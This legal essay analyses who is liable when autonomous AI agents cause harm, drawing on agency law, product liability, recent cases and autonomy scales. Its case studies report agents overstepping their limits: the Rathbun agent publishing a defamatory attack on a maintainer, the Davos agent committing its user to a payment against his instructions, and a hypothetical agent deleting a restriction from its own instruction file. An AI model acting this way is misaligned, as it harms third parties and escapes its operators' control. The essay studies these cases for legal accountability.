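Gabison and Xian illustrate careless selection with a store manager who sends out a delivery worker known for heavy drinking, and the worker assaults customers in their homes. Their example of careless supervision is an auction house that hired former convicts as guards and failed to control them when they threw out and injured customers. For AI, they treat the operator's choice of the original agent as selection, but they think supervision fits better once that agent starts recruiting other agents for subtasks. The care required depends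 on the stakes, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

Another of their hypotheticals shows how far ordinary agency law can still settle liability between firms. A factory owner hires a security company, whose AI detects an intruder and asks a drone company's AI to send a drone. The drone crashes onto a stranger's car, with no human having made a decision at any stage after the intruder appeared. The stranger sues the factory owner and both companies. The security company is probably the factory owner's contractor, so the owner has a good defence unless the owner chose the company carelessly or an exception applies. The court would also ask whether the security company chose its drone supplier carelessly. It could address both questions without deciding whether either AI was an agent.

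### Yao's two analogies

Yao uses both bodies of law. When an AI agent picks its own means to a goal the operator set, Yao compares it to an independent contractor. If those means are wrongful or high-risk, liability should go to the developer or deployer who left the agent unconstrained, and not automatically to the operator. Yao calls it a "computational frolic" when the agent substitutes its own goal. The operator's vicarious liability then ends completely, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the software abandon the shared plan without a check. The answers to Yao's four questions about the log determine which analogy applies.

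The analogies omit the fact that the worker remains liable in the human cases. The roofing firm has to pay the neighbour, and the driver on a frolic can be sued personally. Software cannot pay, so releasing the operator would leave no one to compensate the claimant, and Yao makes the developer liable instead. But the frolic analogy only removes the operator's liability, since agency law does not make a van's manufacturer liable for what the driver does on a frolic. The developer's liability has to come from product law, so the claimant must still prove a defect.

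Treating an AI agent's conduct as a frolic may also release the operator from liability too easily. An employee on a frolic acts for private reasons that the employer did not supply. An AI agent's substituted goal has to come from somewhere else, such as its model, the framework's defaults or the operator's instructions. The Rathbun agent's personality file included an instruction to push back against bullies. If the operator wrote that line and following it led the agent to quarrel with Shambaugh, the operator helped to cause the frolic.

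Yao's main example of a frolic is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm themselves. The user is the victim, so it is easy to say that the user's liability ends. The Rathbun operator was not the victim, and Yao does not release them. Yao's test for that case uses autonomy and warning signs to assess the operator's own fault. The paper's summary of the case lists design defect, negligent misrepresentation and defamation, but neither of the two analogies. Yao is probably right not to release the operator, but reaches that result through negligence and product law.

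### Does supervising less mean owing less?

Suppose Ana and Ben run identical agents on the same task. Ana reads every post before it goes out. Ben types "you respond, dont ask me" and goes to bed. Each agent libels a stranger, and Ana misses the false sentence despite reading the draft with reasonable care. Under a test of who controlled the agent's methods, Ana looks like an employer, who is liable even without being careless, while Ben looks like the homeowner who hired the roofers. Ben is the one at risk of liability if the court asks instead who took reasonable care. A company concerned only with the control test would therefore turn off its approval screens.

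Stating the control test properly removes part of this difficulty. Gabison and Xian point out that courts need to find only that the principal could control the agent, not that the principal did. Ben could have rewritten the instructions, required approvals or stopped the agent at any time. He also supplied the computer and the accounts, and the agent had no other customers and no business of its own. A human who worked on those terms would probably be an employee. So Ben gains little by choosing not to supervise the agent, and Yao's comparison with a contractor looks doubtful for an agent that runs on its operator's machine.

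Even if a court treated Ben's agent as a contractor, the contractor rule would protect him only from liability for the agent's fault, and he would still be liable for his own. A claimant could argue that anyone who gives software a public blog should read what it writes about named people, and that Ben would have caught the libel if he had. Ben told the agent not to ask him, and the claimant could use that instruction as evidence against him.

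Yao takes a similar view of "autonomous mode" settings, which let an agent act without approval. A user's informed and specific choice of such a setting, if proportionate to the risk, may increase the user's share of the fault or support an assumption-of-risk defence. But that defence defeats only a claim by the person who assumed the risk. Shambaugh had not agreed to any risk, so the operator's choice of settings cannot reduce what he may recover. Yao also denies that permission to "send replies autonomously" covers inventing defamatory facts, and considers a system that treats it that way still defective unless it gave granular warnings, limited the permission or checked again before making such statements.

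Direct negligence does not cover every case. The general duty of care in the Restatement of Torts concerns physical harm, and courts are much more reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger only money. Defamation has its own rules on fault, which can bring back the original difficulty. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, but a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Recklessness here requires serious doubts about the statement, and Ben had none because he never read the post. The Supreme Court has held that merely failing to investigate is not reckless, although deliberately avoiding the truth can be. Not reading the post may therefore make Ben less likely to be liable if it libelled a public figure.

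A non-delegable duty to supervise an AI agent would prevent an operator such as Ben from escaping liability by blaming the software or its maker. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and she hit another car. A mechanic had recently overhauled the brakes badly, and she had not been careless herself. The California Supreme Court still held her liable, because a car owner can hire someone to maintain the brakes but cannot pass on the responsibility for them. But courts have developed these duties mostly for physical safety, and would have to extend them considerably to cover a blog.

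Negligent entrustment makes a person liable for handing a dangerous thing to someone they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had begged a gun shop not to sell to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, she killed her father with it, and the Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's entrustment claim to proceed. The doctrine fits a supplier that keeps providing an AI agent to a customer it knows is using it to harass people. It would also fit a manager who gives an untrained employee an AI agent with access to the company's bank account. It fits Ben's case less naturally, because he entrusted a publishing account to software, not a person. Ordinary negligence covers his conduct more simply.

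These doctrines handle Ben's case reasonably well, at least when the harm is physical or the victim is a private person, but they do not settle Ana's. Under negligence, she owes nothing, and the stranger bears the loss if the developer's design was also reasonable. Under the employer analogy, she is liable despite her care. Because software cannot commit a tort, a court using that analogy would have to ask whether the act would have been a tort if a person had done it.

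### Rival accounts

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Anat Lior accepts the employer analogy and argues that those who use AI should be liable for the harm it does, as employers are for harm done by their employees, without proof of carelessness. Ana and Ben would both pay, so neither would gain by supervising less. The drawback is that someone must decide who the "employer" is when a hobbyist, a framework maker and several model companies all had some control. If it is the hobbyist, the victim may win a judgment that the hobbyist has no money to pay.

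Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that rules which depend on a state of mind could leave harm by AI unpunished, because a program has no state of mind to prove. They would judge its conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies that design and use it responsible. They add that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used software in place of a human. This is an attractive answer to Ben, and it would also fill the gap left by the public-figure rule. But the court would have to choose which kind of human worker to compare the program with. Ben would be liable for the libel if he had employed a staff writer, but might not be if he had commissioned a freelancer.

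David Vladeck would assign liability without identifying a principal. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which is mainly about driverless cars, he argues that once a machine makes its own decisions, its makers should pay for accidents that nobody can trace to a human fault. He also suggests treating the companies that contributed to the machine as a common enterprise, so that the victim need not prove which of them was responsible. This would help a claimant who cannot tell whose model wrote an attack. His approach suits a carmaker, which can add the cost of accidents to the price of each car, better than a project that gives its software away. Yao accepts that pure strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence is unavailable.

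Gabison and Xian report the case for strict product liability, which is that users are badly placed to discover or correct defects in an AI agent. But they think that more autonomous agents resemble services more than products, and that negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit those agents better. They do not settle on a single rule. They would have legislators and courts set the default and let providers and users divide the risk by contract. This could work well between a company and its supplier, though the contract cannot limit the rights of an outsider like Shambaugh. They also warn that if only the coordinating agent's side is liable when a group of agents fails, suppliers of the other agents have no reason to improve their agents.

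Mukherjee and Chang, who propose "Operational Agency" as a way to identify human fault from software's observable behaviour, illustrate the problem with a user who asks an AI for a report on market trends. The AI launches several other AIs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The usual forms of copyright liability are hard to establish because the user gave a lawful instruction, did not know about the copying, and may be unable to supervise it. The user has the same advantage under copyright law that Ben had in the earlier example.

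Roman law provides a historical precedent. It did not recognise enslaved people as legal persons, but it made a master liable for an enslaved person's commercial dealings. The master owed the full amount if he had ordered the transaction. Otherwise he generally owed no more than the value of the fund he had given the enslaved person to manage. A similar rule for AI would limit an operator's liability to the spending power it had granted the agent. This is sensible for a bad purchase but much harder to apply to a libel, because the damage is unrelated to the agent's budget.

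On the Rathbun facts, these accounts disagree less about the operator's liability than about everyone else's. The operator set the task, could have stopped the agent and chose not to read what it wrote, so a private claimant could sue the operator under Lior's account, Ayres and Balkin's, or the ordinary law of negligence. Vladeck would look to the makers first. The accounts differ most over whether a careful operator is liable, and there Lior's rule is at least predictable.

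### *Mobley v. Workday*: the vendor as agent

Courts have begun to use these categories in cases about AI, though not yet to divide damages for a tort. Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that Derek Mobley accuses the software company Workday of blocking him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him. Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs. But federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to proceed on that basis.

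Lin reasoned that the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday the task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward, which employers traditionally do themselves. She contrasted this with software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote. Mobley alleged that one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

The agent in this theory is Workday, a company that can make agreements and pay damages, so the ruling does not conflict with the Restatement's comment on computer programs. The ruling shows how delegation can increase a vendor's exposure to liability, because the more judgment the customers handed over, the more Workday looked like their agent. A company that hosts AI agents and makes decisions for its customers could face a similar argument. OpenClaw's maker would be harder to hold liable on this theory, since it supplied a program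 and took on no task for the Rathbun operator.

In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The suit includes claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). The ruling only lets the claims continue, and whether Workday discriminated against anyone remains undecided.

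### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: the user's permission and the website's refusal

A principal can give an agent only the rights that the principal has. That becomes a problem when a user tells an AI agent to shop on a website whose owner does not want the agent there. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can do this on Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. On the record before the court, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon.

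Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit vacated it on 4 August.

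The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the appeals court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On that reading, the user had accessed Amazon and Perplexity had not, so the court avoided deciding whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who used such an assistant.

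An earlier Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), had the opposite result. The court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had agreed. Ropes & Gray explain that the court concentrated on authorisation and assumed without much analysis that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. In the Amazon case, the decisive fact was that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A developer whose own servers log in to a shop on a customer's behalf could therefore get a different result.

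The court also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions, and it noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms bind users, so the customer could face a claim when the developer does not. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that the opinion could lead courts to examine what a provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough, he writes, may cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor. A tort claimant therefore has reason to find out which steps ran on the developer's machines.

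On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep Perplexity off its site, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that by 21 September Amazon had returned to court with an amended complaint and a new accusation, that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the Ninth Circuit. This is an allegation, but if it concerns which computers contacted Amazon, it challenges the fact on which Perplexity won the appeal.

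## Deciding how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted

Yao's phrase "how much autonomy they knowingly granted" combines two questions that a court has to answer: what the operator let the agent do, and how much of that the operator understood. A shopkeeper who installs an agent with every permission already switched on has granted it a great deal of autonomy but may understand little of it, whereas a programmer who opens one folder to a coding agent knows exactly how little that grants. Both answers bear on the operator's own negligence, whether or not a court also borrows the control test from agency law.

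### What the operator let the agent do

No single setting records how much autonomy an operator knowingly granted, so a court would have to infer it from several pieces of evidence. The table compares the Rathbun agent with the agent that agreed to a sponsorship in Davos for Sebastian Heyneman on seven features. The Davos details come from The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the *New York Times* story.

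| Feature | Rathbun agent | Davos agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the goal | Find and fix bugs in scientific software, and blog about the work | Arrange a speech at one event, or at least some meetings |
| Tools and credentials | Its own GitHub account, website and virtual machine | Web search and text messages |
| Reversibility | Maintainers can close a code proposal, but readers can copy a post before it comes down | A promise to pay is awkward to withdraw |
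| Reach to third parties | Volunteer maintainers and anyone online | People connected with the event |
| Spending power | None reported | It could promise money; no report of access to Heyneman's accounts |
| Running time | Days, on a schedule | One night |
| Human review | None before publication | None while Heyneman slept |

A court should focus on whichever of these features made the particular harm possible, rather than adding them all up into a score. For a libel, those are the agent's reach and the lack of review. The Rathbun agent had no known spending power, but that did not protect Shambaugh.

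The operator also grants the agent whatever its credentials allow, even if the instructions mention less. Someone who gives an agent an email password so that it can sort newsletters has also enabled it to write to every client in the address book. In agency law terms, the instruction limits the agent's authority, but the user has still created the risk that comes with the wider access.

### Published scales of autonomy

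Several researchers have tried to summarize such features as levels of autonomy. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), written by the European think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines five levels based on how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. At levels 1 and 2 an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and at level 5 it decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

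Interface would leave most of the liability with users at the low levels and move it towards developers at the high ones. In the summary, responsibility starts to move at level 3, but in the main text users remain in charge through level 3. Interface also suggests that level 5 agents, and level 4 agents with weak built-in checks, may be risky enough for strict liability.

On Interface's scale, more autonomy means less liability for the user, while under Yao's test it means more. They seem to contradict each other because they look at different moments. Interface focuses mainly on control while the agent runs, and it is unfair to blame people for not intervening when they had no way to do so. Yao focuses on the earlier decision to let the agent run like that. Someone who releases a car's handbrake on a hill has no control over the car on its way down, but is still to blame for the crash. Interface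 partly accepts this, warning that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to be "off the hook". It wants users to owe a duty of care when they choose an agent and decide to use it.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define their five levels by the user's role:

1. An operator directs all the work and calls on the agent for help. (This is a much more hands-on role than an operator has in Yao's test.)
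2. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over at any point.
3. A consultant gives the agent feedback and preferences but cannot take over.
4. An approver supplies passwords, helps when the agent is stuck, and signs off consequential actions.
5. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's design choice, separate from the agent's abilities and tools. They would count an agent that runs calculations in the background all day as highly autonomous, even though it can hardly hurt anyone. A court could therefore use the level to establish what chances the product gave the user to intervene, but not how dangerous the grant of autonomy was. If the product came only at level 5, the operator decided only whether to use it. An operator who switched off the approvals in a level 4 product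 made a further decision, which is easier to criticise.

MJ Rathbun reported comments to its operator and could receive instructions at any time, so it was not a level 5 design. By answering "you respond, dont ask me", the operator gave up the consultant's role and became nearly an observer. This is strong evidence of a knowing grant, because the operator had a chance to decide and expressly turned it down.

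*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, without running it. Because OpenClaw's code is public, this could help even after an operator has deleted the machine the agent ran on. But the score would reflect OpenClaw as its maker supplied it, and much of the Rathbun agent's autonomy came from settings that were lost with the server.

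### What "knowingly" could mean

Yao does not define "knowingly". The narrowest reading requires actual knowledge, meaning that the operator was aware of the grant. In *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), a former employee sued over how Intel's retirement plans had invested his savings. Intel argued that he sued too late because it had disclosed the investments years earlier, but he testified that he did not remember reading the disclosures. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a person does not have actual knowledge of a document's contents merely because he received it. A court may still infer knowledge from other evidence, such as electronic records showing that he viewed the document or evidence that he acted on it. The case concerned a pensions statute, but the same problem arises when an operator clicks through setup screens without reading them.

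Deliberate ignorance can count as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court required that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Rathbun operator's "dont ask me" looks like such a step. It is much less certain that the operator also believed the agent was probably writing something harmful.

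The widest reading covers what a reasonable person in the operator's position would have found out, which is the ordinary standard in negligence. For example, a bookkeeper who gives an agent the firm's bank login should check whether the agent can make transfers, and admitting to not having checked more or less concedes carelessness.

A court also has to decide what the operator must have known: that the agent could publish without review, that it might publish falsehoods, or that there was a particular post. Yao's word "granted" suggests that the first is what matters, and the Rathbun operator plainly knew that. Knowledge of the risk matters under Yao's conditions for a waiver, and knowledge of actual trouble belongs with warning signs.

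If only actual knowledge counted, operators could reduce their liability by not reading the agent's settings. Courts could avoid this by using the reasonable-person standard to decide whether the operator is liable, and actual awareness to decide the size of its share. This would fit existing law fairly well, since the Restatement (Third) of Torts already lists a party's awareness of the risk, or indifference to it, among the factors for assigning percentages of responsibility.

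### Defaults, prompts and other evidence of knowledge

A default setting is weak evidence of actual knowledge because the operator may never have seen it. In February 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to approve each action unless they changed the setting, so anyone who ran it without approvals had chosen to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as risky. Two users with identical logs, one from spring and one from autumn, may therefore have known different things about the agent's autonomy.

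Sometimes the person who starts an agent did not choose its autonomy setting. Anthropic mentions a health company, Garner Health, that made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. When an employee there starts an agent, the company has already decided how much review the agent gets. The law normally treats a company as knowing what its administrators know about the matters they handle.

The value of a setup prompt as evidence depends on its wording. Claude Code's command for skipping every permission check has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using it outside isolated environments. An operator who typed that command could hardly deny knowing that it removed a safeguard.

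Other permissions are wider than they look. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that were practically equivalent, because a Python script can do almost anything. A user who meant only to let the agent run their Python scripts has in effect given it access to the whole machine. Most programmers would realise this, but an amateur following an online tutorial might not.

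A single permissions prompt at setup also does little, Yao notes, once a long-running agent has been acting for some time. Someone who allowed an agent to "post updates" in January may have forgotten about it by June, when the agent has moved on to different projects and people.

Advertising can reduce what an operator should have known. If a supplier sells an agent as safe to run unsupervised, a customer who runs it that way is following the supplier's suggestion. A warning has the opposite effect if it arrives in time. Andrew Lee, founder of Tasklet, the agent service Heyneman used, told CBS News in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that agents are "fundamentally hard to trust" and that his business does not recommend them for shopping. He said this after the Davos story appeared, so it does not show what Heyneman knew beforehand.

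An operator's expertise makes it easier to show that they knew about a risk, but only if the expertise covers that risk. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) rates users by their command of the task, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert when the job is to reconcile accounts. That accountant would notice a wrong total but might not know which folders the agent could delete. Inexperience helps an operator deny actual knowledge, but it is a weak defense to negligence. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, and American courts generally make no allowance for beginners either.

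When an agent can edit its own instruction files, it is harder to determine how much autonomy the operator granted and how much the operator knew about. Suppose an operator writes "ask me before posting about a named person" in an instruction file, and the agent later deletes the line. The operator knew that the agent could edit the file but not that it had deleted this line. The line was a weak limit even before the deletion, because the agent was technically able to post without asking. A court should use the agent's accounts and permissions to measure how much autonomy the operator granted, and treat editable instructions mainly as evidence of what the operator wanted.

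The Rathbun agent's personality file ended with an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file. An operator who wrote that line could not complain that the agent had changed the text, though a particular change might still surprise them. But OpenClaw's default file had a similar line, so the operator may have included the invitation without thinking about it.

### When an operator gives up review

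Under Yao's proposal, switching off review can increase an operator's share of the fault only if the waiver was "informed, specific, and risk-proportional". The waiver is informed only if the operator understands what the agent will be able to do unreviewed and what could go wrong. A button labeled "fewer interruptions" does not explain either. To be specific, the waiver has to identify a type of action. "Answer customers who ask about delivery dates" would qualify, but "handle my correspondence" probably would not.

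Yao says less about proportion, but a sensible reading is that the permission must become clearer and narrower as the possible harm grows. One click might be enough to let an agent rename holiday photographs, but it should not be enough to let the agent make factual claims about named people.

The Rathbun operator's waiver meets some of these conditions. The operator obviously understood that nobody would review the agent's replies, and gave the instruction specifically about replies, in response to reports of comments on pull requests. The instruction probably did not also cover a 1,100-word essay about a maintainer's character. The operator had separately told the agent to blog often, which makes the waiver broader but also less specific. Under Yao's approach, this probably increases the operator's share of liability without excusing whoever supplied a system with no further check.

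A waiver does not bind injured strangers such as Shambaugh, because an operator cannot give up someone else's claim. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a waiver even against the person who signed it. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital had required from a patient on admission, partly because a patient who needed treatment could not realistically bargain over it.

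But a waiver can still affect an injured stranger indirectly, because it raises the operator's share of liability and lowers the developer's. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the stranger may be left with a large judgment against a hobbyist who cannot pay. Developers therefore have a reason to collect as many waivers as they can, which is a good argument for Yao's strict conditions.

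### How often people let agents act without approval

An operator accused of carelessness may reply that everyone turns approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence on this for coding agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

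The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, turning approvals off does not by itself show that an operator stopped supervising. A court should ask what the operator did instead, which in the Rathbun case seems to have been very little.

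Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%). About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

Later figures suggest that unsupervised use is common. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users approved 97% of the prompts they did see, which may be due as much to the prompts as to the users.

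A separate study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and each instruction led to around ten actions. Leaving the method to the agent is therefore normal, so a claimant would need to show more than that to prove fault.

These figures have serious limits as evidence of reasonable care. They come from one company, which sells the product and has used its findings to argue against rules that would require approval of every action. Claude itself classified the sessions and tool calls, and checks showed that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. The Claude Code figures also cover only interactive sessions, in which a person starts each turn, whereas the Rathbun agent mostly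 prompted itself.

The type of work matters even more. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls, and programmers can test code and undo most mistakes. An attack on a named person is one of the rare actions that nobody can fully reverse. An operator who cited the 40% figure would be comparing publishing on a public blog with editing code.

### The Davos agent under different settings

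In Heyneman's case, unlike Shambaugh's, the operator was the one who lost money. If he sued the agent's maker, his own fault would reduce his damages, and in many states a claimant who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing. His loss is also smaller than it first appears, because he never paid the 24,000 francs, and the nearly 4,000 euros he did pay let him attend an event he wanted to attend anyway. He would have to show that he would otherwise have paid less.

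The Star reports that the deal went against his original instructions but does not give their wording. An instruction to spend nothing would help him more than one that did not mention money. Lee told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. For example, "get me a speaking slot" and "pay nothing" conflict if the organisers offer slots only to sponsors. A competent human assistant would have told him about the conflict.

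Suppose first that the agent had no access to Heyneman's money through a card or bank login. It could still have done everything The Star describes, because it agreed to a payment and is not reported to have made one. Heyneman would have granted it no power to spend, but an agent that can negotiate by text message can make expensive promises. As the founder of a technology company, he should perhaps have realised that. Even so, his share of the liability ought to be small, because most people would try to prevent an agent from committing their money by withholding payment access.

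A cap of 500 francs would strengthen his position further. Even if it applied only to card payments and so would not have stopped the promise, it would clearly show how much he meant to risk. The maker should then bear most of the loss, unless the screen made plain that promises did not count toward the cap. A cap of 30,000 francs would weaken his case considerably, because the sponsorship would fall within it. He could still argue that he had set the money aside for flights and a hotel, and a court would then need to know what the screen showed when he entered the figure.

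Blanket authority would shift the most responsibility to the operator. If he had written "do whatever it takes to get me on stage, and sign what you need to", knowing that the agent would act overnight, he would have invited something like what happened. The same authority granted through a pre-ticked box would count for much less, since he might never have noticed it. Even a deliberate blanket grant might leave the developer with a share of the liability. Yao does not accept that such a setting covers every legally consequential act, and a five-figure commitment by a tiny startup is a natural point for the agent to stop and ask.

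Lee told the *New York Times* that people might let an agent draft any number of emails but not send one without checking with them first. If Heyneman had that option and switched it off, he knowingly gave up the protection that would have saved him. If he kept it on and approved a message that stated the price, the commitment was his own.

### The UK rules for self-driving vehicles

The United Kingdom has legislated for people who hand control to a machine. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so "safely and legally". The government authorises vehicles that pass. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that each authorisation must specify how to engage and disengage the feature, and where and in what circumstances the vehicle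 passes the test. Parliament left these provisions to take effect later.

The person in the car becomes the "user-in-charge" while the feature is on, if they are in a position to take control but are not doing so. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving instead. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and seat belts. According to *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use*, the immunity ends once the vehicle has issued a "transition demand", asking the user to take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out.

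Interface models its own scale on these rules, but it concedes that no comparable authorisation exists for AI agents. An operator therefore cannot point to an official finding that the agent was safe to leave alone, and must check more for itself. Feng and colleagues offer the nearest proposal, an "autonomy certificate". An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed.

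The Act also protects absent operators less than the analogy suggests. A user-in-charge must be in the vehicle and able to take over, but Heyneman was asleep. His case is closer to a journey with no user in charge, for which the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle as well as an authorised company to answer for its driving. The British model therefore offers little support for holding the developer alone responsible when someone starts an agent and goes to bed.

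The transition demand would work well for AI agents. An agent about to make a contract or an accusation could ask the operator to decide and give them time to respond. If no answer came, it would stop, much as a vehicle should pull over safely if its user does not respond. An operator who answered "dont ask me" would have taken responsibility back. The burden of proof in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is also worth copying. Anyone who claims the immunity must prove that the person was a user-in-charge at the time, and normally that the immunity had not lapsed after a transition demand. Operators usually hold their own settings, so it could be reasonable to make them prove which mode the agent was in.

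Pinsent Masons notes that the Act also makes it an offence to use marketing that is likely to cause confusion about whether automated vehicles are legal on British roads. A similar rule for agents would reduce disputes about what a customer should have understood.

The immunity covers criminal offences, while the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 governs who pays for an accident. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, as Interface explains. In an exception close to Yao's question, the insurer owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the vehicle start driving itself when that was inappropriate. Injured strangers can still claim. The arrangement depends on compulsory motor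 insurance, which people who run AI agents generally do not have to buy.

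## Deciding whether warning signs were ignored

Letting an agent work unsupervised may be reasonable on Monday and careless by Thursday if a stranger complains about it on Wednesday. Yao's test allows for this by asking whether the operator disregarded warning signs. A warning sign is information that reaches an operator or developer before the harm and would lead a reasonable person to check, restrict or stop the agent. Yao's wording leaves open who must have seen the sign and how clear it must have been. A court could approach both points by asking five questions:

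1. What signal arrived, and when?
2. Who received it?
3. What did it indicate at the time?
4. What could the recipient have done before the harm happened?
5. What did the recipient do?

The questions are the same for operators and developers, but different signals reach them. Suppose a landlord uses an agent to collect late rent. The landlord hears from tenants, while the agent's developer hears from hundreds of landlords and has its own test results. A single tenant's complaint about a threatening message may look like a misunderstanding, but forty such complaints from different cities point to a fault in the product, and only the developer can see all forty. Courts admit evidence of earlier accidents with a product if those accidents resemble the one in dispute. Many accept a looser resemblance when the evidence is offered only to show that the maker knew of a danger.

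If a tenant complains to the landlord's office manager, the law treats the landlord's company as knowing about the complaint, even if the manager forgets to pass it on. The law can also treat a company as knowing about a warning sign that nobody noticed, if somebody should have noticed it. In *Anjou v. Boston Elevated Railway* (1911), a passenger slipped on a banana peel on a station platform. Witnesses described the peel as dry, gritty and black, and the highest court in Massachusetts let the jury infer that it had been there long enough for the staff to have found it. With an AI agent, a court could tell from the log how long the problem had existed.

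A signal also has to indicate the kind of harm that occurred, and arrive early enough for someone to act on it. A complaint that the agent sends too many emails is not a warning that it will invent debts. An alert that arrives two seconds before a payment clears is useless unless the agent waits for an answer.

### What notice changes in a claim

Lawyers call this kind of information "notice", and it makes harm easier to foresee. An operator that has already received two complaints about abusive posts can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen the next such post.

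Notice also affects breach, the question of whether the defendant took reasonable care. The standard stays the same, but someone who knows that something is wrong must do more to meet it. After thieves stole the card details of Target's customers, banks sued the retailer, alleging that it had switched off some security features and failed to heed warning signs as the attack began. In 2014, a federal judge in Minnesota held that these allegations were enough for a negligence claim to proceed. Target later settled, so no jury decided whether it had been careless.

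Ignoring a clear enough warning can be reckless, which is more serious than being negligent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people are reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to anyone in their position, and fail to take a precaution that involves so little burden compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference. Recklessness can defeat some defences and contractual limits on liability, and a defendant who had notice of the risk may also bear a larger share of the loss.

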